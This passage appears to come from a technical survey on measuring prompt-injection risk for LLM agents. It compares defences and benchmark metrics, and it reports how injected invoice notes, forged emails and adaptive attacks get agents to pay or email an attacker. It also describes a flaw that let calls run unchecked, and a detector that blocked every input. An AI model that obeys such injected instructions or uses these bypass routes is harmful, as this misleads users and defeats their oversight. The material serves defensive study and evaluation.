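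Ahad and colleagues emphasise that the harmless move changed the score more, on average, than making the action unauthorised did. But a guard acts on the level of a score, and the unauthorised actions did score worse on average, so the signal contains information about attacks. One likely reason they did is that a request naming Alice makes a payment to Mallory less likely, which reduces the user's support for it. A vaguer request, such as "pay whoever sent the bill", would reduce that support less.

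### From scores to decisions

At a threshold of 0, CausalArmor's default, moving the value to a tool changed the decision in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, always from allowing the action to flagging it. Ahad and colleagues then tried every threshold that could change the results. The best thresholds that raised no false alarms caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. Catching many more required flagging harmless actions too.

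These figures come from a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score, because Ahad and colleagues couldn't get the original code. In a rough check with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the reconstruction let through 3.4% of attacks, while Kim and colleagues reported 0.5% for the original. The results are therefore better evidence about the published formula than about CausalArmor as a product.

A false alarm may also do less harm than the threshold results suggest. CausalArmor responds to a flag by rewriting the suspicious text and asking the agent to choose again, so Alice's account number could well survive. The reconstruction triggered on 18 of 26 harmless decisions in a separate set, and cleaning took about 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that these tasks failed.

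They also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor in which a language model applies written rules to the most influential parts of the context. When the external text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones, a much better separation than any threshold achieved. When the text contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind. An attacker might be able to stop a correct payment by adding a conflicting instruction, although the test measured only flags, not whether payments were stopped. In another test, on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also task completion from 60% to 28%.

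AttriGuard, which checks whether a tool call survives when the agent reads a weakened version of the untrusted text, didn't clearly separate the two kinds of action. The table covers 240 calls of each kind:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the second run made an identical call | 70 | 138 |
| Reached the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked overall | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

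The judge, a language model that reads the user's task, blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it saw and 66% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it. The overall difference in block rates may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 36 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions to 15 points higher.

That looks very different from the 0% attack success that He and colleagues reported for fixed attacks. The audit's unauthorised actions are harder to detect because they use the same tool as the authorised ones. The experimenters also supplied these actions, so the audit measures how AttriGuard treats them, whereas an attack must also persuade an agent to take them.

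### What happened when the agents kept going

An agent can try something else after a guard blocks it, so Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on 14 natural tasks from start to finish. Each task had three versions, with no added text, text that agreed with the user and text that conflicted with the user. They ran each version five times with AttriGuard and five times without, for a total of 420 runs. They predicted that AttriGuard would cause a larger loss of authorised outcomes when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed. Each figure below is out of 70 runs:

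| Added text | Authorised outcome, no defence | Authorised outcome, AttriGuard | Unauthorised outcome, no defence | Unauthorised outcome, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicts with the user | 38 | 47 | 17 | 2 |

The predicted loss didn't appear. With conflicting text, authorised outcomes became more common under AttriGuard, although this increase could be chance. Unauthorised outcomes fell from 17 to 2, which is a clearer change. This is good evidence that AttriGuard helps against the one conflicting instruction tested, but the tests didn't include a version of that instruction adapted to the defence.

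The runs also show how blocking an authorised action can harm the user. With conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the user lost the authorised outcome in all nine.

Ahad and colleagues also found a flaw in the version of AttriGuard they tested. If AttriGuard's blocks left every result in a batch empty, the agent's next batch of calls could run unchecked. Of 168 privileged calls, 18 ran unchecked in this way, and two of those had the unauthorised effect. They disclosed the flaw and don't claim that other versions have it.

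### What AttriGuard's definition already allows

The developers of these defences have considered legitimate dependence. He et al. classify a tool call as "observation-driven" only if it requires more influence from untrusted content than the user's task warrants. By this definition, looking up Alice's account number is fine, because the user's request to pay her warrants it.

The word "warrants" is hard to put into practice. AttriGuard's control effect has no separate term for it, so the judgement has to be made when the weakened text is written. A model rewriting a bill, for example, has to treat the amount as a fact and "also pay this account" as steering. If it gets this wrong, the measured control effect will be wrong.

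He et al. exclude what they call pure explicit delegation, where the user lets attacker-modifiable content fully determine the action the attacker wants. In their example, the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file," and an attacker can simply add an item without tricking the agent. They do cover partial delegation. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack.

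The request "do what the email asks" falls between these examples. Suppose Alice's email asks the agent to send a budget to her accountant. A stranger's message, quoted below hers, asks for a copy to go to Mallory. A useful measure would flag sending the budget to Mallory but not to the accountant.

### Separating the action from its parameters

One repair is to let documents supply the details of an action but not choose the action itself. The leave-one-out score makes this easy to write down, because a tool call's log-probability has two parts:

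log P(call) = log P(tool) + log P(arguments | tool)

The score splits in the same way. For the transfer to Alice, the choice of tool contributes ln(0.9/0.45) ≈ 0.7 and the account number contributes ln(10⁸) ≈ 18.4, so nearly all the influence is on a parameter. If the user asked only for a summary and an injection raises the probability of a transfer from 0.1% to 90%, the tool part of the score is 6.8. A threshold on the tool part alone would allow the payment to Alice and catch this attack.

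But it would miss the attack that replaces Alice with Mallory, since the tool part is still 0.7. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case. A user says "pay my latest electricity bill", and a hidden note on the bill tells the agent to send the same amount to another account as a service charge. ToolFilter, a defence that derives a list of allowed tools from the user's request, allows the second payment because the task needs the payment tool.

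Someone has to decide which arguments a document may supply. A message's recipient usually needs more protection than its wording, but an argument's name alone isn't enough to decide how much protection it needs. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, a 2026 paper on checking individual arguments, points out that an argument called "query" might be harmless search text in one tool and a command to change a database in another. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tried to automatically infer the roles of 150 arguments from six outside services. Their method missed about 26% of the arguments that controlled who or what an action would affect.

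Even a correct list of roles doesn't make the other arguments safe. In Ameur and colleagues' main test, their defence stopped all 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths, but 24 of 32 attacks on content fields succeeded. They had deliberately left harmful text sent to an authorised recipient outside the defence's goals. That text may be what matters to a user who relies on a summary or a message.

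The repair doesn't work for "do what the email asks", because the user hasn't chosen an action. Without the email, the model has no reason to send anything to the accountant or Mallory, so both actions have a high tool score. Blocking every action that comes from the email would make the request impossible to carry out. AttriGuard would probably have the opposite problem. Its rewritten text would state that the budget should go to both people, and the second run would still include the user's instruction to do what the email asks, so AttriGuard might allow both calls.

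### Conditioning on what the user delegated

Another repair is to ignore influence within the choices the user delegated. Let D be the set of actions the request permits. The measure could be the probability that the agent takes an action outside D after reading the untrusted text. In the example where a web page determines whether the agent emails Alice or Bob, D contains those two emails. The page can change the probability of emailing Alice from 0 to 1 without affecting the measure. If the page makes the agent email Carol 30% of the time, the measure is 0.3.

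This is a sensible measure of partial injection when the permitted actions are easy to list. It fails for the invoice assistant if D contains both "approve" and "reject", because the assistant stays within D when it obeys "approve this". D has to depend on the facts, so that approval is permitted only when the amount is within the limit. That rule amounts to the specification that suppression needed.

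IntentFlow, a defence by Ameur and colleagues, builds a list of permitted values from the user's request. They designed it partly for the reverse of the Alice problem, where the source is trusted but the value isn't authorised. For example, the user asks the agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. No attacker is involved, so a check on sources alone would allow it.

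In 50 test cases of this kind, a defence that checked only sources allowed all 50 wrong actions. IntentFlow blocked them all and allowed all 50 matching harmless ones. But the experimenters gave IntentFlow the correct list of permitted values for each request, along with a hand-written directory that translated phrases such as "my manager". The result shows how useful the user's intentions are once someone has written them down, but provides much less evidence about whether a system can work them out.

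When the user's request is "do what the email asks", a list built from the request contains no recipients. IntentFlow's strict version would therefore block the email to the accountant as well as the one to Mallory. A list that included everything in the email would allow both. Another version of IntentFlow asks the user about some unresolved cases, so the user has to make the judgement that the request left out. In their tests, Ameur and colleagues assumed that the user always answers correctly.

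### Checking where each argument came from

A defence can check whether each argument came from a source entitled to supply it, instead of measuring influence. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) uses past runs to learn which sources normally supply which arguments. A classifier allows familiar patterns and blocks suspicious ones. When the classifier is uncertain, Agent-Sentry checks whether the values are already on a list and came from trusted sources. A language model then judges any cases that remain unclear.

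An example from Agent-Sentry shows why a list of safe values isn't enough. In some tasks, the user wants to email Lily White. In others, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and an injection tells the agent to email her. Her address is the same in both cases. Agent-Sentry's judge blocks the injected email because the user didn't ask to email anyone.

The judge's task is harder when the user says "pay the bill from bills.txt" and the file contains a new account number, because the number comes from an untrusted file whether or not it is genuine. The judge accepts the number if it appears in the ordinary contents of the bill and rejects it if it comes from an instruction such as "use this account instead". Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this rule won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice.

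Agent-Sentry's results depend heavily on how much users delegate. On its own benchmark, it allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. When trained on that benchmark and tested on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. Part of the drop came from unfamiliar sequences of tool calls. The paper also attributes the drop to prompts that leave every sensitive value to an untrusted file, and calls such prompts unrealistic because a real user would normally give at least one of those values. Weng and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that real users often leave out details and expect the agent to find them. Records of real user requests would help settle this disagreement.

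Weng and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, lets a document support an action if the relevant part of the document fits the user's task. It works roughly as follows:

1. It extracts limits on the task from the user's request.
2. It divides each document into parts and labels each one benign or anomalous, depending on whether it fits the task and has support from earlier benign text.
3. When the agent proposes an action, it finds the parts that support each argument.
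4. It allows the action if the benign parts alone are enough to justify it and the action stays within the task's limits.

This handles the electricity bill well. A second payment still looks like paying a bill, so the task's limits might allow it. But nothing else supports the claim that there is a service charge, so ARGUS labels the claim anomalous and blocks the payment. In another case from the paper, a landlord's notice supplies the details of an update the user wants, and ARGUS allows it.

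Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 320 attacks in which the agent had to use documents to decide what to do. ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 92.5% to 87.5%. MELON let through fewer attacks (1.6%) but completed only 65% of harmless tasks. Without the step that labels parts of documents, ARGUS let through 25% of attacks. Tracing alone therefore achieves little, and most of the protection depends on a language model's judgement about which text belongs in the task.

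People who knew exactly how ARGUS worked then rewrote the attacks to get past it. Overall success rose only to 5.9%, but each rewritten attack was tried only once in the final test, so this test was less demanding than the automated one He and colleagues used. Success rose most, from 2.5% to 15%, for attacks hidden in messages that one agent passes to another. Weng and colleagues explain that such messages naturally contain claims about what someone wanted and what authority they delegated.

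The instruction "Do what the email asks" gives an attacker a similar opportunity. *ToolFence*, another 2026 defence, instructs its judge to accept a value if it really comes from the source the user named. The accountant's address and Mallory's both come from the email, so this rule can't distinguish them. ARGUS might do better by separating Alice's request from the stranger's. That would require interpreting the user's words as "do what Alice asks", which is reasonable but not the only possible interpretation.

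If the attacker forged the whole email, this distinction would disappear. In one of the rewritten attacks, a forged invoice made the attacker's account the only one available, and ARGUS allowed the payment because all the evidence available to it was consistent. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks on who issued a document. A signature could show that Alice wrote the email. But if Alice herself asks for a copy to go to Mallory, the agent still has to decide whether the user meant to delegate that choice to her.

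## Attack success rate as a measure of integrity

Developers usually judge a defence against prompt injection by its attack success rate. For a set A of attacks and a set T of tasks, this is the average probability that the agent reaches the attacker's goal:

ASR = (1 / (|A| · |T|)) Σ Pr(goal reached | a, t)

where the sum covers every attack a in A combined with every task t in T. Testers estimate each probability by running the agent once or a few times and counting the successes.

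Attack success rate is the attacker's expected gain when the goal has a value of 1 and every other outcome has a value of 0. Unlike harm-weighted influence, it averages over the attacks instead of taking the best one, and it doesn't subtract the expected gain without an injection. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long inputs, reports that baseline separately. In its paper-review task, one model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time without an injection and 100% of the time with one.

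Whoever runs the test chooses the attacks, the goal, and the judge that decides whether the agent reached it. Suppose a tester adds "approve this" to a batch of invoices, half of them over the limit, and the assistant obeys the sentence 10% of the time when the amount is over the limit. The result depends on what the tester counts:

| Attacker's goal | Invoices in the test | Attack success rate |
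|---|---|---|
| Any approval | Over the limit only | 10% |
| Approval of an over-limit invoice | All | 5% |
| Any approval | All | 55% |

With the last choice, an assistant that never obeys the sentence would still have a rate of 50%, because it correctly approves half the invoices.

The attack success rate avoids the problem of legitimate dependence only because the benchmark's designer specifies the forbidden outcome. For the transfer to Alice, the designer would write a check for whether money reached Mallory. A payment to Alice would then never count as an attack, however much it depended on the banking tool. The designer has already decided who may receive the money, but nobody makes that decision in advance for every request a live agent gets, so developers can't calculate the rate from ordinary logs. The rate also omits any harm the designer didn't anticipate.

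Researchers don't always define attack success rate the same way. *AttackEval* (2026) defines it as the share of malicious prompts that get past a filter, whether or not the model then follows them.

### AgentDojo's three rates

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, report three figures for each agent:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
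- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated inbox, bank account or calendar after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as if a user had requested it, which shows whether the agent can achieve it at all.

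The original version pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker's goal there. Workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking 16 and 9, for a total of 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 cases. Workspace therefore gets 38% of the weight in the overall average and Slack 17%, only because of how many tasks and goals each has. These weights affect the result because success rates vary widely. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in Slack, while one travel goal never succeeded.

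That travel goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which Debenedetti and colleagues call "partial attacker success". The benchmark counts this as a failed attack, so an agent that emailed the personal information but booked no hotel would get the same score as one that ignored the injection.

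Utility under attack covers damage that the targeted rate misses. An agent that stops working whenever it sees an injection has a targeted rate of 0, but its utility under attack is also 0. Lost utility roughly corresponds to suppression, and measuring it also requires someone to specify the correct result. Most of the models Debenedetti and colleagues tested lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

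If utility isn't measured, a system can get a perfect security score by answering nothing. *PIArena* (2026) tested a detector called Attention Tracker on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. No attack succeeded, but utility was 0 even when there was no attack. The system doesn't respond to any input the detector flags, so the detector had apparently flagged everything.

### Comparing a hijacked model with a willing one

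A hijacked model can also fail because the attacker's task is hard. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, handle this with two measures. In their tests, an application gives a model one task, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the data contains an instruction to do another task, such as summarising a text. The measures are

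attack success value = average of M(reply under attack, correct answer to the injected task)

matching rate = average of M(reply under attack, reply when asked directly)

M is a score suited to the injected task. For classification, it is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For summarization, it measures how many words the two summaries share.

When the injected task was to write a summary and the original task was to compare sentences, GPT-4 had an attack success value of 0.41. It also scored 0.41 when asked directly for the summaries, so the attack worked as well as a direct request, and the low value doesn't mean that it usually failed. The matching rate was 0.82. Averaged over ten models and all combinations of seven tasks, the attack success value was 0.62 and the matching rate was 0.78.

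The matching rate is closer to a measure of obedience because it compares each reply with what the model would write if it obeyed completely. It still isn't the probability that the model obeys when the output is text. A matching rate of 0.82 could mean that 82% of the replies were identical to the direct ones and the rest had nothing in common with them, or that every reply shared most of its words with the direct one. Only the first would mean that the model ignored some of the injections.

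Short answers can also match by chance. If the user and the attacker each ask whether a message is spam, and both messages are harmless, "not spam" is the right answer to both requests. Liu and colleagues therefore chose pairs with different correct answers whenever the two tasks were of the same type.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) provides the nearest existing measure of a partial injection. It places injections in posts and comments on working copies of GitLab and Reddit, then gives web agents simple jobs such as adding a reaction to an issue. The attacker has 21 goals, including deleting a project and changing the user's email address. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two ways of writing the injection gives 84 cases per agent.

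They scored each run twice. For the intermediate rate, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task. For the end-to-end rate, fixed rules checked whether the attacker's goal had come about. These are some of the results without an added warning in the prompt:

| Agent's model | Diverted by the injection | Attacker's goal reached | User's task completed |
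|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with annotated screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, tool calling | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The injection diverted the GPT-4o-mini agent more than half the time, but the agent never finished what the attacker wanted, so its attack success rate was zero. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". It offers little lasting protection, since a more capable model will probably complete more of the attacks it starts, and the models in this test are now old. Debenedetti and colleagues had already found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

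The gap between the two rates measures how often an attack began but did not finish. It doesn't measure how far the attack got, because an agent that clicks one misleading link and an agent that stops just before deleting a project both count as diverted.

The intermediate rate also mixes obedience with ordinary trust in a web page. In half the cases, the injection said that the function the agent needed had moved and gave a link, with the attacker's instructions hidden in the link's address. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was diverted in 81.0% of these cases, compared with 26.2% when the instructions were in plain text. But it completed the attacker's goal in none of the link cases and in 7.1% of the plain-text cases. Clicking a link because a page says a function has moved is often the right thing to do, and a person could do it without accepting any instruction from the attacker.

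### Success within several attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a published attack success rate of 1% as "meaningful risk". The attacker in that measurement adapts and combines several known techniques. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Each attempt here is a whole attack rather than one step within a task.

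Real attempts aren't independent, as figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its rates on a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The shortfall most likely arises because some cases are much harder to attack than others. At the extreme, the attack would always succeed on one case in 100 and never on the rest, so the success rate would be 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

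An experiment on jailbreaks, in which users try to get answers that a model should refuse, shows how much this spread matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled many replies from Llama 2 models to 100 harmful requests. Making the sampling more random left the average success rate of a single reply at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But it greatly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, and even a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries.

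An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than they would if each attempt were independent. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) studied attackers who read each reply before revising their next prompt. The attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw its token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. These were jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden text, so the attackers always saw a reply. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant may never see one, although they could practise on their own assistant.

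Kaneko and Baldwin also give a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε)/I, where ε is the acceptable chance of failure and I is the number of bits each reply leaks. This formula can't be right in general, so their experiments are better evidence than their theorem. A single reply that reveals a yes-or-no secret leaks 1 bit and leaves nothing to guess, but for ε = 1% the formula gives a minimum of seven queries.

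An attacker who sends one message to many people, and doesn't care which of them fall victim, can expect the same number of successes whether or not those successes are independent. At a success rate of 0.2%, an injection that reaches 100,000 assistants will succeed 200 times on average.

### Published rates in 2026

Some developers now publish rates for several numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through content the model reads:

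| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not reported | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not reported | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | 20.0% |

The numbers come from Anthropic, so the gaps between its own models and its competitors' are worth checking independently. 

The rates for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 again rise more slowly than independence predicts, which would give 3.0% and 7.2% within 15 attempts.

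The same model can do much worse in another setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker built with Gray Swan's Shade tool got through to Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, about 14 times its rate on the benchmark. Additional safeguards lowered this to 2.09%. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat gives these figures from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests:

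| Setting for Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | not reported |
| Operating a computer through its graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | not needed |

Safeguards helped in the graphical interface, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and external content.

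### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can't show how a defence copes with an attacker who knows how it works. MELON, for example, stopped nearly all the fixed attacks in He and colleagues' tests but failed against most of the adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern in tests of twelve published defences. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results, saying that the attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but that adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them and human attackers reached 100%.

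Evaluations from 2026 suggest that the problem persists with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks for AgentDojo's tasks instead of using a fixed template. Against an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence, and never succeeded when a filter called PIGuard was added. Against the filter, the generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% in banking tasks. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

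A defence can also fail against an attack that was not designed to defeat it. *PIArena* reports that the PISanitizer defence reduced the success rate of one standard attack on Qasper from 28% to 1%. Another attack succeeded 99% of the time without the defence and 75% of the time with it.

Attack success rate also depends on the choice of user tasks. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to find out. In banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open, 23.2% at the middle level, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. Some of these groups are small, but the order was similar in other environments. A benchmark with few requests like "do what the email asks" will therefore make most agents look safer.

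Defences that check actions outside the model may better resist attacks designed to bypass them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to each tool call, with a small open model on AgentDojo. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They caution that they tried only one handwritten attack on a weak model, and that an automatically optimised attack might do better. A weak model may also fail to carry out an attack that a stronger one would complete.

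### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from jailbreaking that fails the first condition. A paper reported that its method succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, an established method. But the new method counted as successful if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while GCG got only one reply per request. With 392 independent tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. In a separate test, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks reached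 88% on the same model, though that study judged success slightly differently.

Readers could make a similar mistake with the published figures for Claude. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding after 200 attempts, while Opus 4.8 had 7.03% after one. It seems more likely that the newer test used a stronger attacker or a less constrained environment than that the newer model is far worse. Descriptions of a single test can also differ. The Decoder presents the Opus 4.5 figures as results on a general benchmark, but Narisetty and colleagues say they come from coding environments.

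Small details of a test can greatly change the attack success rate. The standard attack on AgentDojo addresses the model by name. Debenedetti and colleagues found that it succeeded 45.8% of the time with no name and 23.7% of the time with the wrong model's name. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that small changes to a website's interface or context can double the rate.

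An imperfect judge can create a difference where none exists. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. It would do this if, for example, its TPR and FPR were 90% and 30% on one system and 76% and 16% on the other.

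False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a true success rate of 0.2% would be measured as about 1.2%, and a true rate of 0 as 1%. In the first case, most of the recorded successes would be the judge's mistakes. Code that checks whether money has moved avoids most of these errors, but it can't detect whether an injection has distorted a summary.

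### What zero successes can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. When no attacks succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is the highest rate that would still give zero successes at least 5% of the time. For n independent trials, this is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n.

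If each scenario is an independent trial, the limit is about 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of at least one success. Zero successes in 129 trials is good evidence that the rate isn't 10%, but 129 trials are too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from a rate of 0. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

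Some common ways of calculating uncertainty fail when no attack succeeds. *AttackEval* uses 25 prompts in each category and estimates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed results. If none of the 25 prompts gets past a filter, every new sample also contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula above gives an upper limit of 11% for the same result.

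Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble one another. AgentDojo's 629 cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and many runs use the same template with different details. If an agent resists that template for one reason, hundreds of failed attacks may show only that this reason still applies when the details change. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

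A larger sample reduces random error but still covers only the attacks in the test. The average success rate over any set of attacks can't exceed the rate of the best attack in the set, which can't exceed the success rate of the best attack anyone could write. So apart from random error and mistakes by the judge, a measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case. The 0% rate for PIGuard was correct for the fixed attack, but the generated attacks showed that the worst case was at least 8.2%.

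The bound applies only to an attacker who knows as much as the tester assumed. In WASP, injections that mentioned the user's task diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 50% of cases, even with a warning in its prompt, while injections written without that knowledge diverted it in 32%. AgentDojo can count a case as a success if any of several attacks works. With four attack wordings, this raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o by about 10 percentage points over the best single wording. The higher rate applies to an attacker who knows which wording suits each request.

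## How influence adds up over many steps

Clarkson and Schneider extended the measure of contamination from a single run of a program to a series of runs on the same untrusted input. In their example, an attacker picks a binary number u, and the program shows the user the bits of u in the positions where the user's input has a 1. Suppose u has four bits and its 16 possible values are equally likely. An input of 0001 reveals the last bit, which leaves 8 candidates and conveys log₂ (16/8) = 1 bit. On its own, an input of 0011 would reveal the last two bits and convey log₂ (16/4) = 2 bits. But if the user has already run the program with 0001, the second run only reduces 8 candidates to 4, which conveys 1 bit. Together the two runs convey 2 bits, not the 3 bits we would get by adding the amounts each conveys on its own.

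Their formula for a series of runs is

C_total = Σⱼ Iⱼ(u, oⱼ | tⱼ)

where tⱼ and oⱼ are the trusted input and output of run j, and Iⱼ is the single-run contamination, calculated with the user's updated probabilities for u. For an agent, u could stand for everything the attacker has written, including pages the agent hasn't reached yet. A second reply about the same email then usually adds little contamination, while a reply about a new email can add as much as the first.

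### Chains and sums

Two simpler rules limit total influence without tracking what the user believes:

- In a chain, where each step sees only the output of the step before, the first input's influence on the last output can't exceed the capacity of the narrowest step.
- With several separate channels, total influence can be as large as the sum of their capacities.

The chain rule depends on using capacities. *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade* (Espinoza and Smith, 2012) studies two-step chains using min-entropy leakage, which measures how much an output improves a one-try guess at the input. It proves that a chain never leaks more than its first step but can leak more than its second. Suppose a secret has ten equally likely values. The first step outputs 0 for one value and 1 for the other nine, and the second step copies that bit with a 10% chance of error. The second step leaks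 nothing about the bit, because the best guess is right 90% of the time with or without the copy. But the copy raises the chance of guessing the original secret from 10% to 18%, a leakage of 0.85 bits.

Espinoza and Smith recover a limit for both steps by using min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage over all input distributions. The second step here has a min-capacity of 0.85 bits, which equals the chain's leakage.

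*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) studies channels that run in parallel. Its theorems assume that once the inputs are fixed, one channel's output doesn't affect another's. The min-capacity of the combined channel then equals the sum of the individual min-capacities if the channels have separate inputs, and is at most that sum if they share the same input.

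For a particular input distribution, adding up min-entropy leakage can give a figure that is too high or too low. One of their examples is a noisy reader that reports a bit correctly 90% of the time:

| Chance that the bit is 1 | Leakage from one reading (bits) | Sum for two readings (bits) | Actual leakage from two readings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

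In the second row, one reading can't improve on always guessing 1, but two readings of 0 can.

Kawamoto and colleagues also prove limits for leakage based on gain functions. For n channels that read the same input, they add a correction of n − 1 times a quantity that depends on the input distribution and the gain function. The correction can make the limit very loose. In the second row of the table, it is 3.17 bits for two readings and about 60 bits for twenty, although no number of readings could leak more than 0.15 bits.

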